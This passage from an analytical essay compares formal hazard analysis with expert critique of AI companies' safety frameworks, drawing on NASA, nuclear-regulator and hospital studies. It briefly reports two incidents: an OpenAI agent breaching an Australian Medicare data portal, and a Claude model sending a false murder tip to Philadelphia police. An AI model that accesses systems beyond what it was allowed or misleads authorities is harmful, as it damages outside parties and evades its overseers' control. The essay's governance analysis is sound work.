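Critics had therefore already published one of the six findings and part of three others. The other two look new, but they make nearly the same point. The best candidate for a finding that critics had not published is that the public documents describe safeguards without naming anyone responsible for keeping the rules behind them up to date.

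That may not be a real weakness. The analysts don't doubt that somebody does the work, since in the FRAM part of their study they assume that the safety team, the company's leaders, and the platform and security staff set these policies. It is also debatable whether a public safety framework should include details such as who maintains a list of permitted commands. Anthropic had given its Responsible Scaling Officer the general duty of overseeing how the company carries out its policy, and that could be enough.

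The finding is still useful to an inspector, who could ask a company who last added a command to the list, who approved the addition, and whether anyone has ever removed one. The company should be able to answer in an afternoon, and the inspector would learn something if it couldn't.

A longer search would probably make the tally less favourable to STECA, because finding another critique could change a point from "not found" to "already stated" but not the reverse. The frameworks have also attracted blog posts, consultation responses and private reviews that are hard to search. Critics may have thought of a point without publishing it, perhaps because they considered it too minor to mention.

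In another respect the tally is unfair to STECA, because it counts SaferAI's review as expert critique even though the review's criteria come from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Without that review, the finding about pausing would no longer count as already stated. Its nearest match would be the Future of Life Institute's remark that "decision-making authority remains unclear" in Meta's framework, and Meta is not one of the three companies that the STECA analysts combined. The finding about cutting deployment back would move to "not found", leaving three findings partly stated and three apparently new.

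One of the STECA study's four authors works at SaferAI, so some of the overlap between the two projects may come from shared ideas rather than from two methods reaching the same result.

The tally also doesn't show that some findings are more precise than others. The panel for the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ each for their safety frameworks. A finding such as "Nobody is named to report incidents" tells a company what to change, which the grade alone doesn't.

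But the SaferAI review was also specific, in a different way. The reviewers gave a score, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of 780 combinations of company and criterion, so they could tell Microsoft that it had designated risk owners and OpenAI that it had no internal audit of AI risk. The STECA analysts had merged the companies into one, so they could identify a missing duty but not which company lacked it. A regulator who wanted to act on the STECA findings would have to check each company's framework.

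*Who Can Say No?* (October 2026) begins by asking who inside an organisation can stop a frontier system, and who answers for the decision if the organisation deploys it despite a serious warning. It demands a named person or body. This suggests that a critic could easily have reached the central question without a formal method. But the essay cannot count in the tally because it appeared four months after the STECA study, and its argument may owe something to that study or to the earlier critics.

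### What critics raised and the analysts did not

Critics also raised a question that the STECA analysts did not. The STECA analysts took the duties in SB 53 as given and asked who performs them, while Kwon and Casper asked whether the duties apply in the first place. They point out that the law covers internal use but leaves key terms such as "extensively" undefined, and that it has no register of the developers it covers. If a company can argue that it does not use a model extensively, naming somebody to write the quarterly summary makes little difference.

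SaferAI's reviewers looked at how firmly companies commit themselves. Many frameworks say that a company "may" do something, or will do it "as appropriate", and a control table can list such an action in the same way as a firm promise. The reviewers also compared successive versions of the same policy, which showed changes that an analyst working from a single version cannot see. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function".

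Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of more capable models if its safeguards proved insufficient. In February 2026, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic published a long explanation, and SaferAI's reviewers credited it for that, in contrast to companies that had weakened their policies without saying why.

The disagreement is largely about competition. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had argued that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if others went ahead with weaker safeguards. Some researchers instead worry that if each company sets its standards by looking at its rivals, one company that lowers its standards gives all the others a reason to follow. In July 2026, an expert panel for the Future of Life Institute said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all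 weakened or dropped promises to pause, which it called "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

Much of this dispute depends on whether a pause by one company would make people safer even if its rivals carried on. People who think it would can still doubt that a company with investors would keep its promise to pause once doing so became expensive. Those who think it wouldn't tend to look to governments to make every developer stop, and then have to ask whether any government would. Anthropic already leaned toward government action in its earlier policy, where it said that if it lowered its safeguards because a competitor lacked them, it would invest in persuading the US government to regulate.

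Carlucci and colleagues used version 3.0 as one of their sources and reported that nobody has a named power to pause. They did not ask whether a person with that power would use it. A company could close the gap in their table by adding one sentence to its framework, but this would not satisfy the critics, because the person named would still work for a company that profits from continuing. *Who Can Say No?* covers both who makes the decision to stop and whether that decision would hold if competitors continued.

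Hazard analysts can include motives if they think of them. Rismani and colleagues traced a badly chosen safety filter to an analyst who had no time to review the data before a launch, and connected this to a profit-driven culture in the technology industry. One of the prompts from Barrett and colleagues is the high value of AI, which makes people dependent on it and reluctant to switch it off. The FRAM analysis of gradual loosening also depends on pressure to be productive.

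Doubts about a plan's basic premise are harder to fit into a hazard analysis, because the analysis starts by accepting the plan as the system to examine. Barrett and colleagues say their framework is not meant to answer whether anyone should train or deploy more capable systems, which many critics of the pause policies consider the main question.

### Two incidents that came to light late

Two incidents from the summer of 2026 provide a limited test of both approaches. In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not hear about it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable",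 according to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026).

Both the STECA analysis and the critics pointed to weak incident reporting. In the STECA analysis, Carlucci and colleagues could find nobody responsible for reporting incidents to the regulator. Kwon and Casper had warned in January that regulators learn only what companies choose to tell them about internal AI systems, and that SB 53 assigns no independent party to check incident reports. On this evidence, neither approach did better, although the critics raised the problem several months earlier.

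*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave OpenAI 10% for sharing information with governments and other companies, because its framework did not specify what it would share, and gave Anthropic 90% for its firm commitments. Each company was later involved in a long delay in reporting an incident, which a reader of the scores would have expected only from OpenAI. The criterion covers much more than incidents, so this doesn't show that the scores were wrong.

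None of these matches should be called a prediction. SB 53 requires reports to the authorities in California, whereas the complaints came from a foreign government and a city police force whose systems an AI model had entered or misled. The STECA analysts drew their system boundary around the developer and considered losses to the developer. That boundary excluded outsiders who need a warning, and no row in the table concerns a duty to tell them.

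The cause may have been slow detection rather than the missing executor. The Philadelphia police complained about how long it took to detect the false tip as well as to report it. If nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip for most of those two months, a named reporting officer would have had nothing to report. To find out whether the missing executor mattered, an investigator would need to know when somebody at each company first learned of the incident, who that person told, and whether anyone then had the job of informing the people affected.

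Chance also explains some of the matches between the listed gaps and later incidents. A list of about 50 gaps covers so much of a company's safety work that almost any later incident will resemble one of them, and weak incident reporting is a standard complaint about young industries. Neither the analysts nor the critics tried to predict which duties were likely to fail, at which companies and how soon, which would have let people count wrong predictions as well as right ones.

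## Has structured analysis found flaws that expert reviewers missed in other fields?

In 2005, two groups listed the risks of a new NASA safety body at the same time. A team of experts interviewed people and held meetings, while the other group used STPA, a hazard analysis method. The hazard analyses of AI developers' frameworks had no such parallel expert review. The NASA case is the closest precedent for analysing an AI governance plan, because the new body still existed largely on paper and its job was to stop managers from making unsafe decisions under pressure.

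### NASA's Independent Technical Authority

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart in February 2003, killing seven astronauts, after insulating foam damaged its heat protection. Leveson (2011) writes in *Engineering a Safer World* that engineers had identified the danger from foam while designing the shuttle, but that NASA had since dropped its process for using in-flight problems to update its hazard analyses.

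The accident investigators found that the shuttle's safety programme was not independent of the manager who ran the shuttle programme. They recommended a separate technical authority like the one in SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme. NASA recruited people with SUBSAFE experience to help design it. Under the new Independent Technical Authority, the chief engineer controlled technical standards and delegated much of this power to senior specialists called warrant holders. A project needed a warrant holder's approval for any exemption from a safety requirement. Warrant holders did not report to project managers or depend on them for funding.

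NASA assessed the risks to this arrangement in the usual way. Specialists in risk analysis interviewed the people involved and held meetings to identify and discuss what could go wrong. An MIT group that included Leveson analysed the same arrangement in parallel, without knowing NASA's results.

The MIT group started from a single hazard, poor decisions by engineers and managers that lead to an accident, and wrote down what a safe organisation would need to prevent it. *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Dulac, Owens and colleagues, 2007) lists these requirements, which include keeping safety decisions independent of cost and schedule and giving staff a way to complain if the safety structure isn't working. The group then drew a control structure showing each office's responsibilities and traced every requirement to the people who were supposed to meet it.

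NASA's plan made nobody responsible for some requirements. For example, nobody had to make sure that engineers and managers were trained to use hazard analyses in their decisions. Staff could raise technical concerns only through the warrant holders, so they had no way to complain about a warrant holder. NASA was moving many safety tasks from the safety offices at its centres to the new authority, but the plan did not make clear who would do them, so each side could assume that the other was doing them. The STECA analysts later found similar gaps in AI frameworks.

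The insight in these examples came from the group's own list of requirements. The group had included "appeals channels" before it checked whether NASA's plan had any. An expert who thought of that requirement could have seen, without drawing a diagram, that the plan didn't meet it. The procedure made the group check every requirement on the list, but it couldn't add one that nobody in the group had thought of.

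The group next adapted STPA's four questions to an organisation that makes decisions. The authority could approve something unsafe, block something safe, take too long, or make a good decision that had no effect. The group applied these to each responsibility. A warrant holder who rules on exemptions could, for example, approve an unsafe exemption, let exemptions become routine, or work so slowly that engineers start to go around the warrant holder. The chief engineer's technical standards could go unwritten, be inadequate, weaken over the years under outside pressure, or fall out of date.

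### About 250 risks against about 100

The MIT group listed about 250 risks, and NASA's reviewers listed about 100. Leveson writes that the MIT list included everything on NASA's, so on the face of it, STPA found about 150 risks that the reviewers had missed.

The main difficulty, which Leveson acknowledges, is that nobody can tell whether NASA's reviewers missed the extra risks or thought of them and left them out. They had a reason to leave some out, because they were only trying to decide what NASA should examine in an upcoming assessment of the authority, and a list of everything that could go wrong would not have helped much with that. A small part of the difference also arose because the MIT group included NASA's administrator, Congress and the White House in the system it analyzed.

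The figure of 150 probably includes a lot of repetition too. Leveson notes that many of the risks listed for different people were closely related, because those people shared responsibilities. If four offices help to maintain technical standards, the risk that standards become outdated can appear four times. Leveson also does not explain how the two lists were matched, which matters because one broad risk on NASA's list, such as "poor standards", could correspond to several narrower ones on MIT's. Potts and colleagues had the same problem when they matched their two lists of hospital risks.

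Dulac, Leveson and colleagues at MIT (2005) write in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* that most of the 250 risks on their own list "appeared to be important and not easily dismissed". But they also found the list too long to use, so they sorted it into immediate concerns, longer-term concerns and matters that routine processes could handle. For example, they needed to know immediately whether people inside NASA supported the new authority, but the question of whether NASA would find good successors to the first warrant holders could wait. The number of extra risks in the immediate group would measure added insight better than the overall total.

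It is also unclear which findings were new. Leveson describes several gaps, such as the missing appeals channel, but doesn't say whether NASA's reviewers had also spotted them.

The comparison also doesn't separate the method from the people using it. Leveson had worked with NASA for years. For an earlier model of the shuttle programme, the group had interviewed current and former employees and read the reports on several NASA accidents. NASA's reviewers may have known just as much, but the two groups differed in aims and boundaries as well as procedure, and possibly in the hours they spent.

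Even after these deductions, the analysis probably found something the reviewers had missed. If only one in ten of the 150 extra risks was distinct, real and useful, the analysis still added 15 findings about an organisation that experienced people had designed and other experienced people had reviewed. The NASA case is therefore decent evidence that STPA can add to an expert review of an institution, though it provides only a poor estimate of how much.

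The group's next project suggests that it was hard to find the time and money for the extra thoroughness. NASA asked the group to study the programme developing new spacecraft, but the group lacked the time and money to complete the control structure and a full list of risks. Instead, it interviewed 44 NASA employees and used their answers to identify risks and build a simulation. In their 2007 report, Dulac and colleagues call this way of finding risks "more classic (and less complete)". NASA's own reviewers had used a similar approach two years earlier.

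### What happened to the authority

The MIT group also examined whether the Independent Technical Authority would last. It added the authority to its simulation of the shuttle programme, which included launch pressure, safety budgets and complacency. It then ran the simulation 200 times, varying its assumptions about the authority by up to 30% in either direction. In more than three-quarters of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time, although its influence slowly declined as success made people complacent. In the rest, the authority gained influence quickly and then collapsed, for example because it had too few resources or no power over operational decisions.

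In the simulation, the number of outstanding exemptions from technical requirements rose only after risk had risen, so an official who watched that number would react late. The number of problems under investigation rose at the same time as risk, which made it a better warning sign.

These simulations covered 1,000 months, but the real authority lasted only about a year in its original form. Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator in 2005, decided to end the system of warrant holders and give technical authority to the existing engineering departments at NASA's centres, with a chief engineer for each project. As in the original design, the engineers who set safety requirements did not answer to programme managers.

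The analysts deserve only a little credit for foreseeing this. They had warned that the authority could not survive without support inside NASA, and they had included the administrator in their control structure. But the warning about support was general, and new leaders often reorganise agencies. Dulac and colleagues acknowledged that NASA was changing so fast that their models, based on a plan from March 2005, already needed updating.

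A list of risks tied to particular posts goes out of date when the posts disappear. Some of the group's findings would still have applied after the reorganisation, such as the danger that exemptions become routine, because somebody at NASA still had to grant them. Others, such as the lack of a way to complain about warrant holders, no longer applied once those posts were gone. AI developers revise their safety frameworks often, so an analysis of one version could go out of date just as quickly.

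The problem that the authority was meant to solve has lasted much longer. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report for 2007* (2008) counted NASA's new model of technical governance among several recent advances. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026) reports that the panel, which advises NASA and Congress, was still stressing the need for strong and independent technical authority in February 2026. In a 2026 reorganisation, NASA made its associate administrator the chief engineer as well. The agency says this will help keep engineering decisions autonomous, but its centre directors also report to the associate administrator, so a senior manager now holds the top technical post.

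### Hidden flaws in nuclear control systems

At NASA, nobody could say for certain which of the listed risks were real. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later ran an exercise that avoided this problem by using systems with known flaws. The NRC wanted to find out whether its staff could learn STPA well enough to review analyses that power companies might submit, and the staff concluded that they would need much more practice first. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) reports that 59 people took part in the programme, from summer hires to staff with more than 20 years of experience. They included electrical engineers, cybersecurity specialists and experts in calculating the probability of accidents.

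In the workshops, participants applied STPA to two real systems from the nuclear industry. The organisers randomly assigned them to groups of two to eight, and an STPA expert was available to answer questions about the method. Each system contained flaws that professional teams had overlooked and that had led to at least one real incident, but the participants did not learn this until they had handed in their results.

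Every group found real flaws, and groups of about four or more did so most consistently. In an earlier exercise, participants who worked alone on a different control system with limited time also found flaws that the original designers and reviewers had missed.

Hiding the flaws from participants strengthened the design because it stopped them from working backwards from a known incident. But all the groups used STPA. No comparison group reviewed the same systems by reading and discussing them, so it is unclear whether the groups found the flaws because of STPA or whether any fresh group of nuclear specialists would have found them.

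The choice of systems makes this a bigger problem than it may seem. Suppose a system has 20 flaws, and any competent review has an even chance of finding each one. The first team finds ten, and engineers fix them. A second team using exactly the same method should find about five of the remaining ten, all of which the first team missed. The second team appears to have beaten the first by five flaws to none, although the two are equally good.

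In practice, the remaining flaws would probably be harder to find than average, so the second team might find only two or three. It would still do better than the first team, which by definition found none of them. Choosing systems because earlier reviewers missed something in them will make the next review look good, whether it uses STPA, FMEA or unstructured discussion. A fairer exercise would also include flaws that an STPA had missed and another method had caught.

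The organisers could easily have added a comparison group by asking half the groups to criticise the systems however they liked. They already had willing staff, real systems, known flaws and random assignment.

The results are also hard to score because Thomas and colleagues don't report how many flaws each group found or missed, or how many of its suggestions were wrong, only that the groups found key flaws. Some participants had expertise in the operating history of nuclear plants and might have recognised an incident without being told about it. John Thomas, who led the project, co-wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson and is one of the method's main developers, which is another reason to want someone independent to judge the results.

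The finding about group size is more modest and easier to believe. Thomas and colleagues recommend teams with varied backgrounds and report that most of the confusion in the workshops was about how the nuclear systems worked, not about STPA. The method could prompt someone to ask what happens if a signal arrives late, but someone in the group had to know the system well enough to answer. That is a reason to doubt that an STPA expert working alone could do much with an AI company's safety framework.

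### Comparisons between formal methods

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, compared STPA with four other methods of analysing digital control systems in nuclear plants, including FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP. Thomas and colleagues cite EPRI's 2013 report, by researchers who did not develop STPA, as evidence that STPA can be more effective than FMEA and fault trees.

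EPRI's research on these methods also led to the conclusion that none was adequate on its own for the hazards of digital systems. In response, Sandia National Laboratories developed a method that combines STPA with fault trees. This seems to conflict with Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA finds everything the older methods find and more, although fault trees could still be worth adding because they can estimate probabilities. For governance plans, the main limit of EPRI's comparison is that it tested formal methods only against one another.

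The Stuttgart experiment has the same limit, but its published figures allow a closer look. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques*, two researchers randomly divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault trees, each on a different system: automatic train doors, anti-lock brakes, and the equipment that warns pilots of a possible collision. They rotated the methods so that each was used once on each system, which kept an unusually good group or an unusually easy system from favouring one method.

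Before each task, the students had two hours of training in the method. They then had up to two hours to write safety requirements for the system's software, and each group merged its members' ideas into one list. The averages were as follows:

| | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements | 0.443 | 0.326 | 0.231 |
| Share of all reported types of requirement | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
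| Time in minutes | 116 | 94 | 88 |

The researchers call the top row "recall", which in most fields means the share of the true items that a search finds. An inspector who finds six of the ten faulty wires in a room has a recall of 60%. The Stuttgart researchers couldn't calculate recall this way because they had no complete list of the correct safety requirements, so they divided the number that each method produced by the total that all three produced.

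Wrong or trivial requirements raise the score, and it does not fall when all three methods miss an important one. The researchers did not report checking the students' lists against known accidents or an expert's list.

Another problem is that the three average scores add up to exactly 1 (0.443 + 0.326 + 0.231). If the researchers had merged duplicates, any requirement found by two methods would have counted towards both scores, so the total would have been more than 1. Either no two methods ever produced the same requirement, which is hard to believe for something as simple as a train door, or the researchers counted duplicates separately. If they counted duplicates separately, three methods that each found the same 20 requirements would each score 0.333, even though none of them had missed anything the others found.

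The scores therefore compare the lengths of the lists. STPA produced the longest, and the differences between the methods were statistically significant. STPA's average share was 36% larger than FMEA's, but the groups also spent 23% more time on it, which accounts for a good part of the gap. The STPA groups used an average of 116 of the 120 minutes available, so they might have written more given more time.

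The number of types of requirement is a better guide to what each method contributes than the total number of requirements, because ten requirements of the same type count only once. On this measure, STPA was only slightly ahead of FMEA. The researchers sorted the requirements into types such as "missing feedback", drawing partly on Leveson's classification of control flaws. STPA analysts use the same kind of classification for prompts, so this scoring may have favored STPA. The two researchers also published an STPA-based approach to software safety with Leveson in 2015.

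The experiment is also small. It had 21 students, but each group handed in one list per task, so the comparison rests on nine lists, three for each method. The students had little experience of safety analysis. Beginners with a few hours of training probably write more with STPA than with FMEA or fault trees. The experiment did not test unstructured review, since every group used a formal method.

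### From machines to institutions

Most of the evidence for STPA comes from machines, where there is reason to expect the method to do especially well. Leveson reports that analysts who applied it to a real missile defence system found several previously unknown ways it could launch an interceptor by accident. Leveson illustrates with a flaw in an example system. Its software tells the launch station to get ready to fire if the operators have authorised firing and the radar has at least one active track, meaning something that might be an incoming missile. The software has three rules for deciding that a track is no longer active, and operators can switch off any of them. The designers had not considered what would happen if an operator switched off all three. No track would then ever become inactive, so an accidental authorisation could activate the launch station with nothing in the sky.

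An expert could easily miss this flaw because each switch is harmless by itself. But once somebody asks the right question, the answer is certain because the software will follow its rules. A programmer can then add the missing case.

Questions about organisations rarely have such definite answers. Leveson points out that automated controllers follow more or less fixed rules, while people change theirs as they learn and as their goals change. The MIT group suggested that a warrant holder might approve an unsafe exemption because of bad information, poor training, pressure from the programme, lack of support from management or too little time. These reasons are plausible, but they would apply to almost any official, and most people who have worked in a large organisation could have suggested them.

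It is also harder to check whether an analysis of an institution was right. The NRC could compare its staff's findings with incidents that had already happened in the same systems, but an organisation may change before anything tests the analysis, as NASA's authority did. Leveson's institutional examples also include the US system for regulating medicines, which approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. Its manufacturer, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 because of suspected heart risks. An MIT researcher then used STAMP, the accident model behind STPA, to study what had gone wrong and whether later reforms were likely to work. Such a study can be a good way to judge reforms, but it cannot show that STAMP would have exposed the weaknesses in 1999, because the researcher already knew about the heart risks and the withdrawal.

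Leveson wrote in 2011 that analysts had experimented less with STPA on organisations than on technical systems, and that more experiments were needed. Hospital studies are somewhat relevant because hospital procedures depend on people, but most of them concern FMEA and SWIFT rather than STPA.

Some kinds of flaw carry over well to AI governance, particularly those that involve timing or the division of duties. In Leveson's missile example, an earlier hazard analysis had found that operators might send a test command to a live launcher. The designers responded by having the launch station report whether it was connected to live interceptors or only to simulators. STPA showed that a test command could still reach a live launcher during the short delay before this report arrived. A rule that requires an AI developer to tell a regulator about changes to a model has the same weakness if the developer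 can make the change before the regulator receives the notice. An analyst can find that gap by carefully checking who knows what and when, without a theory of human behaviour.

How much structured analysis would add to expert critique of an AI governance plan depends partly on how good the critique already is. Professional teams had examined the nuclear systems with established methods and still missed flaws. AI frameworks are newer, and few have had a comparable review, so structured analysis might find more in them. But it might also find less that is new, because the frameworks are public and many of the campaigners, lawyers, researchers and rival companies who read them are looking for omissions, while a nuclear control system has few outside readers. Few of the STECA findings looked new, which fits the second possibility better. However, six findings from one study are too few to settle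 the question, and the NASA case, where the experts were mostly insiders, supports the first.

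## What does structured analysis miss that ordinary expert discussion finds?

In studies in English hospitals, teams using FMEA and SWIFT overlooked problems that staff had already raised in interviews and meetings or recorded in incident reports. At the US nuclear regulator, by contrast, STPA groups found flaws that earlier reviewers had missed.

### Two workshops on one clinic

Potts and colleagues studied a service in north London for people who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Patients visit a clinic every six to eight weeks for a test of how quickly their blood clots, and a pharmacist uses the result to set the next dose. The researchers ran two workshops on the service in one day, using SWIFT in the first and a healthcare version of FMEA in the second. Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, none of whom had used such methods before.

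Both groups had the same facilitators and the same diagram, which divided the service's work into stages, from obtaining the patient list to ending the appointment. In the SWIFT workshop, the facilitators went through the diagram asking questions such as what would happen if nobody obtained the list. The FMEA group discussed how each step could fail and why, then scored each failure for likelihood and severity. The SWIFT group listed 61 risks in two hours, and the FMEA group listed 72 in six hours.

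| | SWIFT | Healthcare FMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Risks listed | 61 | 72 |
| Fully matched by the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly matched | 11 | 14 |
| Not matched | 33 | 42 |

The number of full matches differs between the columns because one broad risk can match two narrower ones. The groups agreed most about the blood test itself, where each listed five risks and four of them matched. They agreed least about scheduling appointments, where they listed 18 risks in total and none fully matched.

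The two groups also disagreed about which risks were serious. The FMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to analyse further. None of the 12 had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven had no match at all, including the risk of recording the wrong dose. The SWIFT group chose three risks as especially important. The FMEA group had listed two of them but rated neither as high.

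Using the same facilitators should have made the lists more alike, since the facilitators had heard the first group's ideas before they met the second. But with only one workshop for each method, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the methods and how much from the participants.

### What the clinic already knew

The researchers also had staff interviews, the minutes of a governance board, and several root cause analyses, which work back from a particular incident, all from earlier safety work at the service. The interviews and root cause analyses strongly suggested that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between organisations, for example because of poor communication between the clinic and patients' GPs, but both workshops largely missed these risks.

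They missed it because the diagram covered only the work that the service directly controlled. The diagram left out what a GP does with a letter from the clinic, so no prompt led either group to ask about it. Potts and colleagues point out that neither method rules out looking at work between organisations. In this case, whoever drew the diagram had excluded that work before the workshops began.

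The groups also neglected patients' understanding of their treatment, which earlier work had identified as a central safety issue. Someone in the FMEA group raised it, but the group "parked" it because it did not fit the structure of the exercise. Potts and colleagues say it never reached the final results. This slightly overstates the omission, because one of the 12 top-rated risks was failing to make sure the patient understands a new dose. The group seems to have kept the part of the problem that belonged to a step in the appointment and dropped the rest, such as whether people understand a drug they take at home for weeks between visits.

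This is more worrying than the missed handovers, which a group can't be blamed for overlooking when its diagram leaves them out. Here an expert had thought of the problem, and the procedure gave the group a reason to set it aside.

Other omissions also concerned things that are hard to draw as a step. The governance board had spent a lot of time on which machine to use for the clotting test and how to check its accuracy, and had discussed whether the rooms were suitable. The workshops largely left out both subjects. Neither group mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles, although the clinics take blood samples. Neither mentioned that the clinic's electronic record might disagree with the paper record each patient carries.

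None of this shows that experts who simply talk will find more than experts who follow a method. The earlier work took much longer than a day and drew on real incidents. The governance board included clinicians from other services, the people who commission the service, and patient representatives, while everyone in the workshops worked for the lead hospital or the university's software team. A clinician from another service would probably mention problems with handovers to that service whatever the format of the meeting. Root cause analysis is also a structured method, so the interviews and board minutes are the better guide to what ordinary discussion can find.

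The comparison with the earlier work was also informal. Potts and Anderson relied on judgement and did not count matches. Potts had helped to lead the incident investigations, so the researchers knew which problems to look for. They don't report how many of the workshops' risks were missing from the earlier work. The study is good evidence that both workshops missed important things that people at the service knew, but it can't show which approach found more.

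### Estimating what both groups missed

Potts and colleagues estimated how many risks both groups had missed, using a version of the animal-population formula that works better for small numbers:

Estimated total = (N₁ + 1) × (N₂ + 1) / (N₁₂ + 1) − 1

They counted each partial match as half a match. The overlap is then 22.5 from the SWIFT column of the table (17 plus half of 11) and 23 from the FMEA column (16 plus half of 14). With an overlap of 23, the estimate is:

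(62 × 73) / 24 − 1 ≈ 188

Potts and colleagues estimate a total of 190 risks, the formula's result for an overlap halfway between 22.5 and 23. Together, the two groups listed about 110 different risks (61 + 72 − 23), so by this estimate they missed about 80. Each group alone found roughly a third of the total.

The estimate depends heavily on how partial matches are counted. It falls to about 150 if they count as full matches and rises to almost 260 if they don't count at all.

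The formula also assumes that the groups work independently and that every risk is equally easy to find, and neither assumption is safe here. Suppose a clinic has 200 risks, 100 obvious and 100 obscure, and two groups each find 60 of the obvious ones and 10 of the obscure ones. By chance, they would share about 36 obvious risks and one obscure risk. Each list has 70 risks, so the simple formula gives 70 × 70 / 37, or about 132 risks instead of 200. When both groups tend to miss the same risks, the estimate is too low because their agreement about the obvious ones looks like evidence that few risks remain.

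The extreme case is a risk that neither group could have found. Problems with handovers lay outside the diagram, so they added nothing to either list or to the overlap, and the estimate would be 188 however many there were. The estimate covers only risks inside the diagram, and it is probably too low even for those, because the groups shared a diagram, facilitators and professional backgrounds.

The estimate could instead be too high if the SWIFT questions drew attention to one kind of risk and the FMEA questions to another, because the lists would then overlap less than they would by chance. With only two lists, nobody can check which kind of dependence is present, so *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources. Analysts of a governance plan could do the same by adding a third group, ideally one that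 has not seen the other groups' diagram.

### Two teams using the same method

Shebl (2010), in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, compared two teams that used the same method. Both teams came from the same NHS trust, and each carried out an FMEA of how hospitals use vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that can damage patients' kidneys or hearing if the dose is wrong. The teams had the same leader and facilitator, followed the same rules and reached each decision by consensus. Shebl and two colleagues published the comparison in 2009.

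The teams described the process in much the same way, from prescribing the drug to stopping it. Each then listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. Shebl gives the overlap as 17%, but that counts each shared failure twice in the total of 100. Of the 83 different failures, about a fifth were on both lists, and each team found about a third of what the other found. The result at the warfarin clinic was similar, and the groups there used different methods, so much of their disagreement may have come from differences between the people rather than the methods.

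Shebl attributes some of the differences to who was on each team. The team with a laboratory manager made laboratory analysis a separate step, and the team with four pharmacists added two pharmacy reviews. The teams proposed 65 changes between them, and nine of these appeared on both lists. Almost any hospital review might recommend several of the nine, such as training staff, employing more of them and making guidelines easier to find.

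Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, then compared the teams' lists with the trust's incident reports. They found 22 relevant incidents over three years. Thirteen were of types that the teams had listed, and nine were of types that neither team had listed. Of those nine, seven were omitted doses, the type of failure that staff reported most often, and two were prescriptions for the wrong route, such as a drug prescribed by mouth when it should go into a vein.

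A more generous judge might have counted those seven as matches, raising the teams' total from 13 to 20 out of 22. Both teams had listed doses given at the wrong time, and a dose nobody gives is arguably the extreme case of a late one. But a forgotten dose may need a different safeguard, because a nurse who gives a dose two hours late knows about it.

The incident reports are also a poor standard for judging FMEA. Shebl and colleagues cite a study in which a hospital's reporting system picked up only about 6% of the harmful events that researchers found by reviewing patients' records. Thirteen out of 22 is therefore not a reliable success rate for FMEA. Still, the reports show that the teams missed a common problem that anyone could have found by searching the trust's own database.

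The researchers also asked 56 health professionals who had not taken part to comment on the completed analysis. Only three replied, all senior doctors. One pointed out that the teams had left out failures to check for allergies and to record the patient's weight and age. This is the most direct example of expert critique adding to a hazard analysis, because the doctor just read the results without following any procedure. But another had nothing to add, and three replies are too few to say how often such a reading would help.

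A later study found similar omissions. Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, compared a list of 36 possible failures in lung radiotherapy with 38 incidents that staff at their hospital had reported over two years. Thirteen of the incidents were not on the list, including six delays and three problems with appointment times. The team had concentrated on ways a treatment could go wrong, such as a badly drawn target, and given less attention to delays.

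### Why multiplying scores misleads

Many FMEA teams calculate a risk priority number by multiplying three scores, each usually from 1 to 10. The scores are only rankings. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning.

Gilmore and Rowbottom's list of failures included giving the first radiotherapy session to the wrong patient. The team scored this 10 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 2 for difficulty of detection, which multiply to 40. The list also included coaching a patient's breathing during treatment when the patient didn't need it, which can enlarge the area that receives radiation. This scored 5 × 8 × 10 = 400, so by this measure it was ten times as urgent as treating the wrong patient.

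The order of those two could be right, because staff check patients' identity and would probably notice the mistake. But the arithmetic doesn't establish it, because the ranking depends on a choice of numerical labels that nobody has to justify. If the team had labelled the worst level of severity 200 instead of 10, every failure would have kept its place on the severity scale, but treating the wrong patient would have scored 200 × 2 × 2 = 800. Gilmore and Rowbottom also tried sorting the failures by severity first and using the other two scores only to break ties. Treating the wrong patient then came near the top, and unnecessary coaching dropped out of the top ten.

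Teams also use the scales differently. The two teams Shebl studied gave their 17 shared failures total scores of 1,165 and 4,518. One team scored giving a dose at the wrong time at 100, and the other scored it at 576. Their lists of the five most urgent failures did not overlap, so a hospital would have spent its money on different problems depending on which team it asked.

Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, quotes an editorial in which Shebl and the same two colleagues complain that numerical scores give "an unwarranted impression of objectivity and precision". They add in their 2012 study that teams may start working to lower the scores instead of making patients safer. An AI developer that has to publish a risk score would be tempted to do the same, because changing a likelihood from 4 to 3 would be easier than adding a safeguard.

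### Missing branches

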